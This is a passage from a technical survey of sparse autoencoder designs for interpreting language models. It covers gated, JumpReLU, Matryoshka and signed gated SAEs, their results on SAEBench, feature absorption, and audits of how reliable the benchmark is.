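For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar study on Gemma 2 9B. For each of the three designs, they picked the SAEs with an L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150 at each of nine sites. Five raters each judged whether one latent from each of the 81 SAEs was mostly monosemantic, for a total of 405 latents. This time the examples covered the full range of activation strengths. The three designs received similar ratings.

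With 135 latents per design, the test could reliably detect only a large difference. If the correct answer is Yes for half the latents in each of two equally good designs, their scores can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance.

A random sample of 135 latents would also contain fewer than 0.1 very frequent latents on average, because they make up so little of the dictionary. The ratings therefore don't reflect that gated SAEs have the fewest of these latents, even though a researcher looking at the active latents on a given token will see a frequent latent far more often than a typical one.

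Gemini Flash, a Google language model, rated a much larger sample, 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. For each latent, it read texts along with the latent's activations, rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the activation on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but the scores varied far more within each design than between designs. The averages also combine SAEs with very different L0 values. A randomly initialised JumpReLU SAE scored much lower, though still clearly above zero. Gemini made its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the explanation, so a high correlation does not show that the explanation holds for other texts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the three designs are similarly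 interpretable, and add that it is unclear how well either kind of rating tracks what makes an SAE useful.

### Tests with known answers

Interpretability ratings cannot be checked against known correct answers. Models that play board games come close to allowing such a check, because anyone can work out from the moves where each piece stands and then see whether a latent tracks it. Karvonen and others (2024) used chess and Othello models to compare gated SAEs with baseline SAEs and with p-annealing, a method that gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. But the board-game measures do not apply to language models, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests that uses language models.

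An SAE trained on artificial activations can be checked against the exact directions used to build them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench-16k, a data set of activations built from 16,384 known directions, each standing for a concept. About two thirds of the concepts are arranged in 128 trees. Within a tree, a concept can occur only with its parent, as "pig" implies "mammal", and two children of the same parent never occur together. One score compares the SAE's decoder directions with the true ones. Another measures whether each latent is active when its best-matching concept is present.

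Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. None was a gated SAE. One of the designs was JumpReLU, but it learns its thresholds differently, so its results cannot be used in place of results for the gated SAE.

### Feature absorption and Matryoshka SAEs

Chanin and others described feature absorption in 2024, a fault that arises when one concept implies another. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along a separate direction, (0, 1). On the word "short", the model's activation is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this activation by setting both latents to 1.

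The SAE can also reconstruct "short" with one latent, by giving the "short" latent the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41 and leaving the "begins with S" latent inactive. The reconstruction is still perfect, L0 falls from 2 to 1, and the sum of the activations falls from 2 to 1.41. But the "begins with S" latent now stands for "begins with S, unless the word is 'short'". Karvonen and colleagues describe latents that might respond to 95% of the words with a given first letter and miss an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who read only the strongest examples would not notice the missing words.

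Gating does not prevent feature absorption. It corrects the strengths of active latents, whereas absorption makes the code sparser while keeping the reconstruction accurate. L1 and L0 penalties therefore both favor absorption, and in a TopK SAE it frees a slot for another latent.

SAEBench measures absorption with first letters. It trains a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction in the model's activations that indicates each letter, and then identifies the SAE's main latents for that letter. Let M be what these latents contribute along the probe's direction, and A what other latents contribute in their place. Where the main latents fall short and others make up for it, the score is

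absorption = A / (A + M)

In the example, M is 0 and A is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, so the score for "short" is 1. If the main latent supplied 0.4 and another latent 0.6, the score would be 0.6. SAEBench averages the scores over the words that the probe classifies correctly, counting words without absorption as 0, and reports one minus the average so that a higher result is better.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in December 2024, penalize absorption because each nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "begins with S" latent but not the "short" latent. On the word "short", its squared error is 1 if the "begins with S" latent is active at the correct strength and 2 if it is inactive. Training therefore pushes the general latent to stay active, and the specific latent only has to add what is missing.

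### How gated SAEs did on SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs in seven designs: baseline (ReLU), gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. Their main results come from SAEs with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order with a learning rate of 0.0003, and the target L0 ranged from 20 to 640. The shared recipe removes the training differences that complicated the first gated study, although the training runs were much shorter than in the JumpReLU study.

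Apart from loss recovered and absorption, the benchmark has six tests.

*Sparse probing* tests how well a few latents can detect a property such as the language of a text, the profession of the person it describes or the sentiment of a review. It selects the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. The main results use a single latent.

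*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for instance, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. The test then zeroes the latents most closely linked to gender (20 in the main results) and measures accuracy on a balanced set. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

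*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, then sets the latents linked to one class to zero. The score is the accuracy lost by that class's probe minus the average accuracy lost by the other probes. For example, if that class's probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose an average of 2, the score is 0.18.

*RAVEL* tests whether editing a model's latent activations can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the test copies selected latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others.

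The *unlearning* test sets latents that respond to biology texts to negative values whenever they activate, then measures how far accuracy on questions about dangerous biology falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%. Gemma-2-2B was capable enough for only one of the existing question sets.

In *automated interpretability*, GPT-4o mini describes a latent and then predicts which of 14 passages activate it. Ten of the passages are random, so a model that never predicted an activation would be right on about 71% of the 14.

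Many of the scores depend heavily on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues compare the designs over a range of L0 and refuse to combine the tests into one number. The designs ranked as follows:

| Test | Gated SAEs | Other designs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | fourth of seven | BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU ahead; Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU behind |
| Loss recovered, L0 from 100 to 500 | level with most | p-annealing and ReLU behind |
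| Absorption | better than ReLU, worse than p-annealing | Matryoshka best |
| SCR, TPP and RAVEL | better than ReLU | Matryoshka best |
| Sparse probing, one latent | little separation between designs | Matryoshka best at the usual L0; ReLU best overall, at an L0 above 200 |

Reconstruction quality partly predicted these results. The baseline ranked last on loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. But reconstruction quality did not predict the results among the newer designs. P-annealing reconstructs activations less well than the gated SAE but shows less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth on loss recovered but first on five of the eight measures, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR.

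The effect of dictionary size shows even more clearly that better reconstruction does not always bring improvement in other qualities. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved in every design. Absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR worsened in most. A gated SAE with a larger dictionary may therefore achieve a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction but be worse at representing a concept with a single latent. The Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million latents, showed the same pattern.

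The best L0 also differed between tests. Low values helped automated interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise.

These rankings may not hold for other models. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the reconstruction results were similar, but Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think small models may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work.

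### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, audited six of its tests in 2026. He first ran each of them five times on one JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed. Any variation in the score was therefore noise in the test. Multiplying the standard deviation by about 3.9 gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can reliably detect:

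| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was added to the benchmark later. Karvonen and colleagues compared the seven designs using the original version, where a lead of 0.03 could be noise. On TPP with 50 latents, another SAE would need to score almost twice as high as this one before a single run would be enough to distinguish them.

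Chanin also followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents set to zero, their SCR and TPP scores fell during training, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. SCR fell for two of the four even with only 10 latents set to zero. On the artificial data, SCR scores at the larger settings fell as the SAE's true quality rose. He concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs.

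That weakens two of the four results on which gated SAEs beat the baseline. The results on RAVEL and absorption remain. RAVEL scores vary little between reruns, but RAVEL needs a real language model, so the artificial data cannot confirm that it measures the right thing. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific fault rather than measuring general quality. The same problem weakens the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs lead, but they also lead on RAVEL and absorption.

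Small differences between designs are even less reliable. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different random seeds. On several tests, including SCR with 10 latents and the original sparse probing with one, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Precision is therefore an advantage of reconstruction as a measure, but it can still measure the wrong quality. These results also mean that SAEBench cannot settle whether gated, TopK or JumpReLU latents are better when their scores are close.

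### SAEs and simple probes

None of these tests shows whether a researcher needs an SAE. To detect a known concept, a researcher can label some texts and train a linear probe directly on the model's activations. The probe can use any direction, not just those an SAE learned without labels, so it can use information that the SAE loses in its reconstruction error.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of their tasks. On RAVEL, a method that learns its directions from labelled examples scored 0.87, compared with 0.706 for the Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit. The supervised method had an advantage because it has more parameters to fit and trained for ten passes over the data, while the test for SAEs allows two. Karvonen and colleagues included it to show what was achievable. Among the studies that have cast doubt on SAEs relative to supervised methods,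 Chanin cites one by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose tests became the 113-dataset version of sparse probing.

A second criticism is that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained SAEs but kept their directions near the random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

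Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly lower than for SAEs on the trained model, so much of the score does not depend on anything the language model has learned. Sparse probing and SCR scores did differ clearly between the two models. But a probe with access to the whole activation was still right 84% of the time on the random model, compared with 94% on the trained one, so high probe accuracy alone does not show that training gave the model a concept.

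SAEs have outperformed other methods that learn without labels in some tests. In sparse probing on Gemma-2-2B, every SAE in the suite did much better than a single coordinate of the residual stream, which scored 0.65. Gemma Scope latents also scored well above MLP neurons and principal components, the directions of greatest variance, on automated interpretability. Shi and colleagues review the negative results and still find that SAE latents help with detection and intervention in particular settings, such as monitoring a concept or editing a model. They also stress that different tests support different claims. A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but to show that the model *uses* it, researchers must change the activation and measure the effect.

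The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. A comparison with a probe starts from a concept that someone has already labelled, and on that task the evidence favours the probe. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so it may find a concept that nobody would have thought to label. SAEBench's supervised tests cover only the small share of latents that match a labelled concept, and they do not measure how often SAEs find such unanticipated concepts.

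## Gates for signed activations

A linear probe gives positive scores to texts with a property and negative scores to texts with its opposite, so it uses both ends of one direction. A latent in a baseline, gated, TopK or JumpReLU SAE uses only one end, because its activation is never negative. If a language model represents "pressure too high" and "pressure too low" as opposite ends of one direction, each of these SAEs needs two latents with opposite decoder directions to represent both.

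Classical sparse dictionary learning allows negative strengths, and the sign distinguishes the two ends of a direction. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, suggest that losing negative strengths is one reason SAEs have steered models less well than a difference of average activations, which uses examples from both ends.

### Selecting latents by absolute value

An AbsTopK SAE keeps the K pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If the pre-activations are 2, −3 and 0.5 and K is 1, TopK keeps 2 and AbsTopK keeps −3.

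Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B, and found that AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. They also steered two of the models to resist harmful requests. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, the safety score rose from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 80.6 with the difference of averages. In the other three tests, the difference of averages did slightly better than AbsTopK. They did not include a gated baseline, and they varied the sparsity of the JumpReLU SAEs by adjusting the threshold by hand, which may have put those SAEs at a disadvantage.

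The reconstruction result did not hold up in a later test. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained both designs with the same recipe on Pythia-160M, and AbsTopK had a higher error than TopK, 0.177 against 0.166. AbsTopK also had the higher error on an image model. It did reconstruct better on artificial data whose true strengths were both positive and negative, and it was more reproducible on Pythia-160M. When Nelson and colleagues retrained an SAE from a different random seed and matched its decoder directions to those from the first run, the average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.87 for AbsTopK and 0.81 for TopK.

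### A gate with a dead zone

AbsTopK has the same drawback as TopK, a fixed number of active latents on every input. Zhu and colleagues left a version with thresholds to future work. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built one by giving the gate two thresholds. For a latent with decoder direction d, the gate path computes

t = d · (x − b_dec)

π = αt + β

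where α is a learned positive scale and β a learned bias. The latent's activation is then

f = ReLU(g₊t + b_mag) if π > δ₊

f = −ReLU(−g₋t + b_mag) if π < −δ₋

f = 0 otherwise

The thresholds δ₊ and δ₋ bound a dead zone in which the latent is inactive. Outside it, the magnitude path estimates the latent's strength with its own positive scales, g₊ and g₋, and a bias b_mag.

The loss keeps the three terms of the original gated SAE, but the penalty and the auxiliary loss now use a signed value:

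q = ReLU(π − δ₊) − ReLU(−π − δ₋)

The value q is how far π lies outside the dead zone, with a minus sign on the negative side. The penalty is λ times the sum of |q| over the latents, and the auxiliary loss measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the q values.

Take a latent with α, g₊ and g₋ equal to 1, both biases zero and both thresholds equal to 1:

| | Positive input | Small input | Negative input |
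|---|---|---|---|
| t, which here equals π | 3 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Gate | open, positive | shut | open, negative |
| Latent's activation f | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Signed value q | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Contribution to the penalty | 2λ | 0 | λ |

The activations 3 and −2 keep their full strength, while the q values have shrunk by 1, as in the gate path of an ordinary gated SAE. An ordinary gated latent would output 0 for the negative input, so the SAE would need a second latent with direction −d to represent it.

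The encoder has no separate matrix because t uses the decoder direction. If the penalty could change t, it would distort the dictionary, so Wieciech and colleagues block that gradient. The penalty and the auxiliary loss therefore train only the gate's scale, bias and thresholds. In the original gated SAE, the penalty also affected encoder rows that the gate shared with the magnitude path.

Separate thresholds are unnecessary. With δ₊ = 1.5, δ₋ = 0.5 and β = 0, the gate opens on the same inputs as with both thresholds at 1 and β = −0.5. Separate scales made almost no difference in practice, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend one threshold and one scale per latent.

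### How much width a signed latent saves

Suppose that an SAE has to represent N features, and that a share p of them come in exactly opposite pairs. A non-negative SAE needs one latent per feature, so its width H equals N. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the pN/2 pairs and one for each of the (1 − p)N other features:

(1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

The dictionary can be half the size only if all the features are paired. If a fifth of them are, it can be 10% smaller.

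The signed latent costs three extra parameters, two thresholds and a second scale. Since the encoder shares the decoder's directions, a latent otherwise has about n parameters, where n is the number of entries in the activation. The signed SAE is smaller overall if

(1 − p/2)(n + 3) < n

which gives p > 6/(n + 3). For n = 2,048, this is 0.29% of features.

Features that are not exact opposites can also share a latent, but with some reconstruction error. If two features are equally common and equally strong, never occur together, and have directions whose cosine c is zero or negative, the best single axis for both leaves a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length unexplained. This fraction is zero for exact opposites and one half for perpendicular directions.

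On artificial data built from 128 signed axes, the saving matched the formula. A signed SAE with 128 latents had the same mean squared error as a gated SAE with 256 (0.00996), while a gated SAE with 128 had an error of 0.01298. An SAE with signed activations and soft thresholding had an error of 0.01109, and its activation strengths needed scaling up by about 25%, so signed latents still need a way to avoid shrinkage.

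### Tests on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B

Wieciech and colleagues at Amazon Web Services trained SAEs on the MLP output, attention output and residual stream at a middle layer of two open models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They ran each setting with three random seeds. They mainly compared signed SAEs with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768.

At three of the six sites (the two MLP outputs and the residual stream of Pythia-1B), the narrower signed SAE's average frontier had an R² at least as high as the gated SAE's at every L0 that both covered. At the other three, the gated SAE's R² was higher by at most 0.025. To recover 75% of the loss at the MLP output of Pythia-1B, the signed SAE needed an L0 of 50 and the gated SAE needed 59.

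The largest differences were in dead latents. At an L0 of 64, the share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed SAEs than in the gated SAEs across the six sites. The gated SAEs had trained badly, with 54% to 57% of latents dead on the residual streams, 74% and 82% on the MLP outputs, and 92% and 94% on the attention outputs.

Multiplying the published shares by the widths gives the approximate number of live latents in each SAE at this L0. "Half" means 16,384 latents and "full" means 32,768.

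| Site | Live, signed half | Live, gated half | Live, gated full | R² of signed half minus gated half | R² of signed half minus gated full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | 16,400 | 8,600 | 8,600 | +0.017 | +0.016 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | 7,000 | 2,700 | 2,600 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | 16,400 | 16,100 | 15,000 | +0.0001 | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | 16,400 | 7,900 | 5,900 | +0.013 | +0.022 |
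| SmolLM3-3B, attention | 11,100 | 1,800 | 1,900 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | 13,800 | 15,500 | 14,200 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

Doubling the width of the gated SAE added almost no live latents anywhere and often removed some. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary gated SAEs trained on an image network. At the same λ, 3,970 latents were live in an SAE with 4,096, but only 3,733 were live in one with 8,192.

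The "half-width" signed SAE thus had about as many live latents as the gated SAE on the residual streams, and about twice as many or more elsewhere. Its R² clearly improved only on the MLP outputs, where it had roughly two to three times as many live latents. Signed activations made no real improvement on the residual streams, where the half-width gated SAE kept about 95% or more of its latents alive. The results are therefore weak evidence that signed latents save width by pairing opposites, and better evidence that the signed design keeps more latents alive under this training recipe.

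The gated baseline's design and training may be part of the problem. It also used its decoder directions as encoder rows, whereas the original gated SAE has a separate encoder matrix. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that more latents kept working on MLP activations when the matrices were separate. Training was also short. If the stated batch sizes count single activations, each SAE was trained on about 58 million, compared with more than a billion in the 2024 study. Wieciech and colleagues also tuned the signed SAEs' starting thresholds for each site, a setting that gated SAEs don't have.

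However, more live latents do not guarantee a better reconstruction. At both attention outputs, the signed SAE had several times as many live latents as the gated SAE but a slightly lower R². AbsTopK, which kept a separate encoder, had no dead latents at the MLP output of Pythia-1B. Its R² at full width was still only 0.666, compared with 0.711 for the gated SAE and 0.741 for the signed one. The gate seems to add something there that signs and live latents alone do not provide.

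The size of the half-width signed SAE's lead over the full-width gated SAE at that site is uncertain. An appendix lists the signed SAE's R² as 0.717, which would make the lead 0.006 instead of 0.016.

### Training without the auxiliary loss

The 2024 study did not test the effect of removing the auxiliary loss. Wieciech and colleagues removed it from signed SAEs at the MLP output of Pythia-1B. About 98% of latents died, and loss recovered fell from 0.785 with the complete design to roughly 0.27.

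The two figures come from SAEs of different sparsity. Without the auxiliary loss, L0 stayed near 2 whatever the value of λ, while the complete design had an L0 of 64. This failure to reach a higher L0 is strong evidence for the argument in the original paper that the gate needs the extra training signal. The weight of the auxiliary loss mattered little, as values from 0.3 to 3 gave the same frontier to within 0.001 in R².

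### The collapse at full width

The signed SAE failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B when it had 32,768 latents. At an L0 of 64, its R² was about zero, while every other design there reached at least 0.99. Its worst run had an R² of −4.3.

Wieciech and colleagues traced the failure to the thresholds, which they had held fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 training steps. In the reported runs, the error typically began to climb about eight steps after the thresholds started to learn. They changed the delay or lowered the weight on the auxiliary loss in twelve new runs, and all twelve collapsed.

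The remedy was to reset a dead latent's thresholds whenever resampling revived it. No run with these resets collapsed, although 4 of 16 shorter runs at full width still got noticeably worse during training. The successful half-width SAE at this site had used resets and the failed full-width one had not, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of width. Without resets, most half-width runs collapsed too.

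Wieciech and colleagues recommend combining resets with thresholds that start near zero. At the MLP output of Pythia-1B, however, starting the thresholds at 0.001 without resets left 27% of latents dead, compared with 0.8% when they started at 0.1. The ordinary gated SAE, which has no such thresholds, was stable in all 24 runs on SmolLM3-3B's residual stream.

### What the two sides of a latent mean

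Between 4% and 77% of signed latents, depending on site and width, were active enough on both sides to measure. To test whether the two sides were opposites in meaning, Wieciech and colleagues drew 150 such latents from the half-width SAEs. Two language models classified the relation between the sides from sample texts for each, without being told which method had produced them.

The judges agreed on a label for 135 latents and found a coherent opposition in only two (1.5%), one of which separated concrete, countable nouns from abstract plurals. The two sides seemed unrelated in 64% of the 135, compared with 65% when sides were paired at random from different latents. AbsTopK latents and pairs of gated latents with nearly opposite directions did no better. The judges' agreement was only moderate, and both could make at least partial sense of both sides in just 36% of the signed latents, so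 they may have missed some oppositions. Still, the audit does not support the "pressure" example as a description of what signed latents learn. Training rewards any pairing that reconstructs well with few active latents, whether or not a person could name it.

Interventions gave a different result. Wieciech and colleagues set a latent's activation to a strongly positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and recorded how each edit shifted the model's next-token log-probabilities. They scored each latent by the negated correlation between the two sets of shifts, so 1 means exactly opposite effects. The 146 signed latents averaged 0.83. Edits of the same size in random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because moving either way mostly disrupted the model similarly. Pairs of nearly opposite gated latents, tested against each other, also scored below zero.

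A researcher can therefore use one signed latent to push a model's predictions in opposite directions, even when the texts that activate its two sides have nothing obvious in common. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99, so this ability seems to come from the sign and not the gate. Wieciech and colleagues did not run sparse probing or RAVEL, so it is unknown whether signed gated latents detect concepts or edit single facts better than ordinary gated ones.
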